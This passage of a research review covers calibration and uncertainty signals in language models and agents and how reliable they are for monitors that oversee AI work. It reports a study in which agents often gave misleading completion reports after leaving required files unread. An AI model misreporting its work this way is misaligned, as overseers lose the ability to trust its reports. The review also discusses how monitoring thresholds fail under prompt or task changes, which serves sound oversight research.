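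The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, that ended the experiment. The filter probably caused both drops, because it had removed almost all the low-confidence examples. Nearly all of the remaining 1,107 questions had targets close to 95%, so the model could fit them by outputting 95% every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format. But the model now almost always reported either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, for an ECE of roughly 0.18. Recalibration could correct those two values, but a monitor would still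 have only two levels of risk.

Accuracy was again about 50%, so the filter cannot explain that loss. On a different test, MMLU, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The positive result comes from one small model and one training run, so it needs a replication planned in advance. The failed version is still a useful warning that a model can't learn to express doubt from examples that contain none.

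### Missing knowledge or bad reporting?

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to report it. If so, better training or a good probe could recover most of what a monitor needs. If the knowledge is partly missing, no method of questioning the model will recover the missing part, and the monitor has to check answers against another source.

The best evidence that models have information about their uncertainty but report it badly comes from training that carries over to unrelated subjects. In Finlay and colleagues' study, calibration training on mathematics alone raised the larger model's AUROC on trivia from 0.597 to 0.857. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model which trivia it knows, so it probably had that information already and learned to report it. The Qwen3-8B results on mathematics also fit this explanation, since agreement and the companion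 both ranked answers far better than stated confidence did.

On other questions, every method reached a similar limit. None of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues tried on the smaller model raised its AUROC on GPQA above 0.622. On Ni and colleagues' factual questions, token probabilities, agreement and the companion all scored between 0.71 and 0.74, although they use the model in quite different ways. A better method might extract more, but the simplest explanation is that the model contains little further information about which of these answers are wrong.

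OpenAI's analysis gives a reason to expect this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could still be well calibrated if it learned that it is unreliable about birthdays and reported low confidence for all of them. But it would have much more trouble telling which of its answers are wrong.

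Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Bad reporting seems to account for more of the problem in mathematics and common trivia, and missing knowledge for more of it in obscure facts and hard science. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether the two directions stay separate in larger models. Developers of frontier models could run the same probes on their own systems, but customers who see just the text can test only the stated confidence and how much the model's answers agree with each other.

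## Can AI agents tell whether they will succeed at a long task?

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and can estimate its chance of success at any point. On software and research tasks, most agents have expected to succeed far more often than they did. Their estimates also did little to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones before the work was finished, and on some tasks this was still true afterward.

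### Why many steps change the problem

A model that rates one answer judges something it has already produced. An agent that forecasts a long task must also judge work it has not done yet, and small errors in that judgement add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, each with a 97% chance. An agent that puts each step at 99% is only two points too optimistic per step, but

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.544, \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

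so its forecast for the whole task is about 27 points too high.

Real steps also affect each other. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, gives the example of an agent that makes up an argument for a tool call. The tool returns a misleading result, which corrupts later decisions and may even make the agent more confident at the next step. Rating each step separately would miss this, because the later steps can all be reasonable given what the agent now believes. However, an agent can sometimes recover from a bad step by going back and trying something else.

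In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore defines the target as the outcome of the whole attempt. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, and Y is 1 when the attempt eventually succeeds, the confidence at that step should be

$$c_t \approx \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

A good AUROC on this target can be misleading, because the agent might just know which tasks are easy rather than recognise that an attempt is going well. Even the step number helps predict the outcome, since failed attempts tend to run longer and so a late step is more likely to come from one.

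### A test on 100 software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, from the task description and existing code; at three points during the work; and afterwards, from the finished code change. The estimating agents had read-only access, so they could not run the tests.

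The table compares the average estimates with the real success rates. It also gives the AUROC, with 95% intervals where the paper states them.

| Model | Succeeded | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

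Every estimate was far too high. Always forecasting a model's overall success rate would have been more accurate for all three models. For GPT, that constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.2275 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for the estimates made before the work and 0.40 for those made afterwards.

Most of the errors were overestimates of the chance of success, which are the dangerous kind. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

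### Before the work starts

Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the later ones drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the task's difficulty. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk as finding the exact name of a setting without an outside reference. The reviewing agent gave the finished patch an 82% chance, but it failed.

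Asking several models did little to protect against wrong predictions. Before the work began, all three agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A larger study also found that models are overconfident before they start a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, to attempt them. They turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a failure would have serious consequences. Most were still better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better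 at this than weaker ones, but more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from their own failures. They offered each model nine coding contracts, one at a time. Each paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one, and the model could solve about half of them. When the model accepted a contract, it saw the result before deciding on the next.

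Even after repeated failures, every model predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The models largely acted on the probabilities they reported, which suggests that poor forecasts, rather than poor use of them, caused most of the losses.

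### While the work is under way

A warning is most useful to a monitor during the work, when it can still save time or prevent damage. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' average estimate of their chance of success fell between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

This growing doubt predicted failure poorly because it grew about equally in successful and failed attempts. The average confidence of the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but only because its average estimate moved closer to its real success rate. Its AUROC was 0.53 both times. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from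 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes that figure is very uncertain.

Barkan and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way in some models. They had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and asked for a probability of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than the rest.

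The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to look for signs of confusion in the record of the work. A rise or fall in confidence may therefore reflect how researchers asked about it as much as how the work is going.

On research tasks, an early estimate can fail to predict the outcome because the agent later changes its plan. *Last Step Matters* tested five open models on answering difficult questions by searching the web. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through and less than 0.70 after 90% of the steps, but it reached 0.85 at the end. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per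 attempt. Confidence before the last change had almost no correlation with the outcome. After that change, the correlation rose steadily, reaching between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps later.

A monitor that flagged every attempt in which the agent's confidence was below 80% would have gained little from checking halfway. About 68% of the attempts flagged at that point failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. If the monitor had checked at the end instead, 95% of the flagged attempts would have been failures, but it would have caught only 46% of all failures.

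Estimates made halfway through were more useful on command-line tasks, where three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. The agents changed direction less often on these tasks, possibly because commands create and alter files, which makes it harder to start again. An early problem may therefore be more likely to affect the result.

### Training on the final outcome

Hathidara tried to improve the estimates an agent makes during a task by rewarding it for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent was based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, four versions of this training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115.

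Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so always forecasting a 5.7% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, the same or slightly better.

Ranking also improved over the first three steps, where the step number is almost no help in predicting the outcome. The AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to remove differences in difficulty, and found no improvement on ALFWorld. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same comparison showed an improvement of 0.07 in the first three steps. A monitor could use such an agent to choose which tasks to hand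 over, but would have less reason to rely on it to detect when an attempt has gone wrong.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues also told the agent that reviewed each finished patch to look for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. One patch that failed had added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

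Lower estimates improve calibration whenever a model is overconfident, so better calibration does not prove that a reviewer has found real bugs. A prompt that only makes the reviewer more pessimistic should lower its estimates equally for good and bad patches, while one that helps it find faults should lower them more for bad patches, which would also raise the AUROC. The table shows the results.

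| Model | Average drop, good patches | Average drop, bad patches | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's estimates apparently just became more pessimistic. Recalibrating its original estimates worked much better than changing the prompt and brought the ECE down to 0.01. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the estimates would still have given a monitor little help in choosing which patches to check.

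Even the 0.01 error may be too low. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about four percentage points away from an accurate forecast, so Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks.

For Gemini and Claude, the larger drops on bad patches suggest that the reviewers found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The extra checking more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

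Combining estimates also meant choosing between calibration and ranking. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44. Taking the lower one improved the ECE to 0.32 but reduced the AUROC to 0.57.

### What finished work reveals

Final estimates were surprisingly weak on SWE-bench Pro, given that they worked well on web research and terminal tasks. Part of the reason may be that these reviewers could only read the patch, while an agent in a terminal can run its program and a research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question. The models were also different, so this explanation remains untested.

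Running tests may not solve the problem, because agents often write tests based on their own misunderstandings. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 55,487 coding submissions from ten models. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the evaluators' hidden tests almost as often (8.3%) as submissions overall (8.6%).

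Agents' written reports of what they did can also mislead. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

Results for later models are mixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their estimates had little correlation with their actual scores. In a follow-up with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%.

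Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. It scored 96.8% on average, which left little room to overestimate, so this may be another case of underconfidence on easy tasks. When the work went very badly, it was overconfident too. On one large program, both newer models estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. These experiments were preliminary, and a score estimate is not quite the same as a probability of success.

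### Acting on hidden facts

Agents may also have to act on things they cannot observe. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested this with a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal. The software recorded the true answer.

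Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it had put the chance that the captured piece was royal at 50% or more. The piece was royal in one of them, with none of the 22 in the first batch of games and one of the 40 in a replication. At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for giving every remaining piece the same probability.

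Flash-Lite also had the worst calibration in Confidence Bench, so it is not a typical model. Joshi tested four other configurations with far fewer captures:

| Configuration | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 22–79% |

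The task may have been close to impossible. Once the rules no longer revealed the royal piece, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, including one with full access to the game's internal state. The result therefore shows that Flash-Lite reported high confidence with almost no basis for it, but not that the models reasoned badly about the available clues.

Counting wins would not have exposed the problem. In one game, Flash-Lite assigned a 70% probability of being royal to one piece, 20% to another, and none to a third. It then captured the third piece for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

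Usable reports also became less common as the games went on. The share of Flash-Lite's replies that contained both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities fell from 85.6% in its first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, with the same reply format, it fell only from 85.8% to 65.7%. When Joshi tested isolated positions instead of whole games, 89.3% of the replies were valid. A short test before deployment would therefore have overstated how often a monitor would get a usable report.

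### What 100 tasks can establish

The 100 tasks used by Kaddour and colleagues are enough to establish overconfidence on this kind of work. Chance can easily move a success rate measured on 100 tasks by about nine points in either direction, so GPT's true rate is probably between 26% and 44%, far below the 73% it predicted. The gaps for Gemini and Claude are also much too large to be due to chance. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested, across much larger sets of tasks.

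The sample is too small to show how well the models rank tasks by their chance of success. GPT's estimates after the work have an AUROC of 0.58, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so they could be useless or fairly helpful. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing it from about ±0.12 to ±0.03 would take 16 times as many tasks, or roughly 1,600.

The advantage of asking agents before they start is uncertain for the same reason. It appeared in all three models, but they attempted the same 100 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have influenced all three results.

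Each model also attempted each task only once. A single failure could mean that the task was beyond the model or that the attempt was unlucky, so the results cannot show whether a model knows how difficult a task is or recognizes that a particular attempt is failing. Telling them apart would require repeated attempts at the same tasks, as in Hathidara's experiments.

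## What happens to uncertainty signals when conditions change?

Calibration describes how a signal behaved on one set of cases. It can fail when the inputs change, when tasks succeed more or less often than before, or when someone updates the model or its prompt. Most tests of such changes found worse calibration, sometimes much worse. In one test, a threshold that kept errors below 10% under one prompt allowed 20% errors under another. But some signals still worked well on new questions or new agents, and simple arithmetic can correct for a new success rate if nothing else has changed.

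### Inputs, base rates and versions

New kinds of input can break calibration even if the model handles each kind of question as well as before. Calibration holds only on average over the cases that share a score. Suppose a model reports 80% on two kinds of question, and gets 95% of one kind right and 65% of the other. If both kinds are equally common, 80% of these answers are right and the report is calibrated. If the harder kind grows to 90% of the questions, the share of right answers falls to

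$$0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 65\% = 68\%$$

although the model still reports 80%.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data are a further problem because nothing in training determined what score they should get. For example, the digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Inputs can also lose information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this loss from the usual tests of unfamiliar inputs, in which the evidence for the right answer is still there. Without that evidence, confidence should fall however familiar the input looks.

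A new base rate of success changes what a report implies, even if successes and failures each look the same as before. When an agent moves to a setting where most tasks fail, signs that usually accompany success will appear on more failures because there are more failures overall.

Updating the model or prompt can change the scores themselves. Answers that used to get 70% may now get 90%, so an old threshold or recalibration map no longer fits. Different kinds of change often happen together. For example, harder tasks usually involve both unfamiliar inputs and a lower success rate.

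### What a 90% report means after the base rate falls

Suppose a model's reports of 90% were right 90% of the time in a setting where 70% of tasks succeed. An operator then uses the model where only 35% succeed, which was GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in the software test in the previous section. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Bayes' rule then takes the form

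$$\text{odds after the report} = \Lambda \times \text{odds before the report}$$

where Λ, the likelihood ratio, measures the evidential strength of the report. It is the frequency of a 90% report among successes divided by its frequency among failures. In the old setting, the odds were 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 before the report and 0.9/0.1 = 9 after it, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{9}{7/3} = \frac{27}{7} \approx 3.86$$

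In the new setting, the odds before the report are 0.35/0.65 = 7/13. If Λ is unchanged,

$$\text{odds after the report} = \frac{27}{7}\times\frac{7}{13} = \frac{27}{13} \approx 2.08$$

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{27}{27+13} = 67.5\%$$

About a third of the tasks with a reported 90% chance of success would now fail, instead of one in ten.

The operator can correct every report the same way, by multiplying the reported odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, which is 3/13 here. To accept only tasks with at least a 90% chance of success, the operator would have to raise the threshold for uncorrected reports to 97.5%. The correction keeps the reports in the same order, so it does not change which tasks look riskiest.

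The operator needs some observed outcomes to estimate the new base rate. The 100 tasks in GPT's test put that rate between 26% and 44%, so the corrected figure would lie between 58% and 75%.

The assumption about Λ is harder to check. It is reasonable if the new setting has the same kinds of success and failure in different proportions, but wrong if failures on the new tasks look more like successes. In the extreme case, the report provides no evidence, so Λ is 1 and a reported 90% means only a 35% chance of success.

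### Confidence on damaged images

Image classifiers have the longest record of tests with changed inputs. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident and that temperature scaling could remove most of the calibration error on images like those used to fit it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) examined whether such corrections still work when the images change.

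They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested them on copies of the images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Ideally, a network's confidence falls with its accuracy as the damage gets worse. They compared unadjusted confidence, temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages the results of many runs.

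Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased. With slight damage, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. With heavier damage, temperature scaling still did better than no correction, but its error rose sharply. Ensembles held up best, and dropout also did better than temperature scaling. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy damage, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

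Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. Suppose five networks must choose between two classes, and each is 95% confident in its choice. If all five agree, their average confidence is 95%. If three choose one class and two the other, the average for the winning class is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 59%. The networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, which lowers their average confidence. Temperature scaling adds no such information about an image, because it applies the same correction to every one.

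Recalibrating on old data can make predicted probabilities worse when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues simulated such a change in a set of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing some of the input values. Temperature scaling then gave worse Brier scores than no recalibration. Dropout had better Brier scores than ensembles on the most heavily altered advertisements, and another method was the most robust on handwritten digits.

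In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble had 95.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on clean CIFAR-10 images. At the strongest level of image damage, its accuracy fell to 57.5% and its ECE rose to 0.206, though it was still the best calibrated of the four methods compared. Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes, which averaging their predictions does not remove.

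A more accurate model does not reliably give better uncertainty signals when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite and aerial images. On clean images, the more accurate models were usually also better at ranking their own errors (rank correlation 0.73). Under simulated cloud and sensor noise, this pattern no longer held, and in the worst case the correlation reversed to −0.53. Correcting the confidence scores afterwards still left large calibration errors.

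### The same pattern in a language model

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested its token probabilities on three other sets. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their method, EUA-Cal, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of a copy saved early in training, before overconfidence sets in.

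| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (training task) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

Calibration transferred almost perfectly to SciQ, where the model was as accurate as on the training task. On the other two sets, calibration error grew nearly as much as accuracy fell. If the ordinary model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97.5% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence would then have dropped by only about two points while its accuracy dropped by 21. EUA-Cal halved the error on CommonsenseQA to 0.125, which is still seven times the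 method's error on the training task.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen target, rather than trying to make each probability accurate. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this approach to language models that judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

The operator first chooses a target error rate α, say 10%, and collects n comparisons whose human verdicts are known. The model judges each one and gets an uncertainty score. For a candidate threshold λ, let $S_i$ be 1 if comparison i has a score at or below λ, so that the system accepts the judgement, and let $E_i$ be 1 if the judgement is wrong. SCOPE picks the largest λ that satisfies

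$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,(E_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

Each correct judgement a threshold accepts subtracts 0.1 from the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.9. If a threshold accepts 200 judgements, it can include at most 19 errors, because 19 × 0.9 − 181 × 0.1 = −1. With 20 errors, the observed error rate would be exactly 10%, but the sum would be 0 and the threshold would fail. The margin of 1 allows for the next, unseen case, which could add at most 0.9. For new comparisons, the system accepts any judgement with a score at or below λ and leaves the rest to someone else.

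The guarantee does not require calibrated scores; poor scores only mean that the system accepts fewer cases. In tests of four models on three sets of comparisons, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted judgements were wrong, while the share accepted ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%. On one of the three sets, 18–25% of the judgements accepted using a simple confidence cut-off without calibration were wrong.

The guarantee does require exchangeability, which means that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues met this condition by randomly assigning half of each set to calibration and half to testing. They note that new benchmarks, new prompts or strategic behaviour by a model could weaken the guarantee.

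*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested conformal methods, which produce intervals meant to contain the true value a set share of the time. When new cases resembled the old ones, four of these methods came close to the intended share on all seven engineering datasets. The share fell when the new cases differed mildly from the old ones and collapsed when they differed severely. No method that had to answer every case kept its intended share at the most severe level of shift.

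### When the mix, the test or the prompt changes

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested several realistic changes in conditions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They aimed for at most 10% errors among accepted answers and used token probabilities as the confidence score.

One test changed only the proportion of hard questions. The researchers set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC-Challenge, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, just under the 10% target. With the average so close to the target, chance variation pushed the error rate above 10% in 47% of repeated trials, compared with 11% on the original mix. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of trials that exceeded the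 target rose from 9% to 32%.

Salem and colleagues defined hard questions using each model's own scores, which could have produced part of this effect automatically. When they used another model's scores instead, the threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the failure rate to 2–7%. A stricter version lowered Qwen's error rate to 1.8% but accepted only 48% of answers, compared with 85% for the single threshold.

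Moving a threshold from one test to another caused the opposite problem. A threshold set on MMLU-Pro, the harder test, accepted 28.8% of Llama's ARC-Challenge answers and none of Qwen's or Gemma-3-4B's. Thresholds set on ARC-Challenge accepted 70% for Llama, 85% for Qwen and 29% for Gemma-3-4B. The models made so many mistakes on MMLU-Pro that only a very strict threshold could meet the target there. Using that threshold on easier questions is safe but of little use, because a monitor would send most or all answers to a human. Moving a threshold from easy questions to hard ones is more dangerous, and the test with more hard questions was a mild case of this.

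Another pair of tests gives weaker evidence about transfer. A threshold set on one collection of general-knowledge questions accepted no answers on another, and Salem and colleagues concluded that thresholds do not transfer between such tasks. But thresholds set on 500 questions from the second collection also accepted no answers, so the models or their scores may have been too poor to meet a 10% target.

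New labelled examples restored Llama's performance on ARC-Challenge fairly quickly. A threshold based only on new examples accepted 28% of answers with 50 of them, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. With 25 examples it accepted none, for a mathematical reason. The method requires 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the target. Even if a model makes no errors on n examples, the highest error rate consistent with that result is

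$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 11.3% for n = 25. At least 29 accepted answers without an error are necessary to get below 10%.

Changing the prompt produced the most dangerous failure. The table shows Qwen's results on the same ARC-Challenge questions, first with the threshold set under the default prompt and then with one set under the prompt in use.

| Prompt | Errors, old threshold | Accepted, old threshold | Errors, new threshold | Accepted, new threshold |
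|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The old threshold worked well with the formal prompt. With the reasoning prompt, fewer answers passed it, but the error rate among them nearly tripled, so the same score no longer indicated the same risk. An operator could have noticed the drop in accepted answers without knowing which were right, but a drop alone looks like extra caution. Only grading the answers would have revealed the rise in errors.

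### Outcome predictors on unfamiliar agents

Some monitors use a separate program that reads the record of an agent's work and predicts whether the agent will succeed. These predictors are trained on existing agents but may later have to judge new ones. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested this on 4,989 attempts by ten agents at the same 500 software tasks. For each agent, Cao trained a predictor on the other nine. The predictor ended an attempt early once it gave success or failure a probability of at least 95%.

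On average, predictions of success transferred well. Their mean confidence was 96.6%, only 1.9 points above the share that came true. But an operator who looked only at the average would have missed a gap of 18.6 points for gpt-5-mini. The predictor ended 235 of that model's attempts as successes, and 51 of them had failed.

The base-rate calculation explains part of the difference between agents. Predictions of success were generally less reliable for agents that succeeded less often, as the calculation implies. Cao corrected each agent's predictions with the same odds formula, using that agent's real success rate. The correction reduced gpt-5-mini's gap from 18.6 to 14.2 points, so most of the error had some other cause. When Cao retrained the predictor on different groups of agents, a gap of about 14 points remained.

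The drop in the average gap overstates how much the correction helped with predictions of failure. The gap fell from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but Gemini 3 Pro accounts for most of that change. All of that model's attempts in the test data had succeeded, so all 25 of its predicted failures were wrong. Without those 25 cases, the average gap was about 4.2 points even before the correction.

Cao also checked whether the predictor's errors varied widely between agents. Cao trained a predictor on eight agents, tested it on the remaining two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. After the base-rate correction, the typical difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a widespread problem. The large errors were concentrated in a few combinations of agent and predicted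 outcome, such as gpt-5-mini's predicted successes and Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures.

Results from the second set of tasks, which agents carried out through a command line, did not settle whether those errors come from the agents themselves. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to count as a prediction of success for any of gpt-5-mini's attempts, so its gap could not be measured. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was 6.2 points, but the interval around it included zero. Predictions of failure transferred well, with a median gap of about one point across 27 agents. That figure again includes a correction based on each agent's real success rate, which an operator would not know before seeing some results.

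### Moving a confidence probe to another subject

A monitor that reads a model's activations has a similar problem when the subject changes. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on five open models to estimate, before the model answers, whether it will be right. The method first trains a probe on activations recorded after the answer, when more information is available. A second probe learns to predict the first one's estimates from activations recorded before the answer. Once trained, the second probe can estimate how reliable an answer would be without the model having to generate it.

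With 500 training examples, these probes had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.23 on new questions from the same datasets, depending on the model. On a different dataset in the same domain, such as another set of mathematics problems, the ECE was between 0.25 and 0.31. For all five models, this was lower than the ECE of a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers, so the method's benefit transferred within a domain.

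The method did not transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.56 and 0.63 regardless of the number of training examples, and it had no consistent advantage over the simpler probe. Kale reports this as a negative result and claims transfer only between datasets within one domain.

Even the successful transfers were poorly calibrated. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. A forecast of 50% for every question would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than any of the figures above. The probes might still be useful for ranking questions by risk, which ECE does not measure.

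Uncertainty signals can remain reliable on new subjects. CoCal's companion network was trained on mathematics but was about as well calibrated on factual questions. It had far more training examples than Kale's probes and used activations from after the answer rather than before it. Either difference could explain why it transferred better, and nobody seems to have tested them separately.

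## Is an accurate failure estimate enough to decide when to intervene?

An accurate failure estimate is often not enough, because it measures how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, not whether intervening would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Control* that a monitor made much better decisions when trained on the results of interventions than when trained to predict failure. Handing over to a stronger model when uncertainty passes a threshold can still save money, but confidence that the agent will succeed is a poor guide to preventing serious harm.

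### The same risk can call for different actions

Let h be the record of an attempt so far. For each action a that the monitor could take, such as letting the agent continue, handing the task over or quitting, let $Q_a(h)$ be the expected value of the result after subtracting costs. The intervention advantage of action i is

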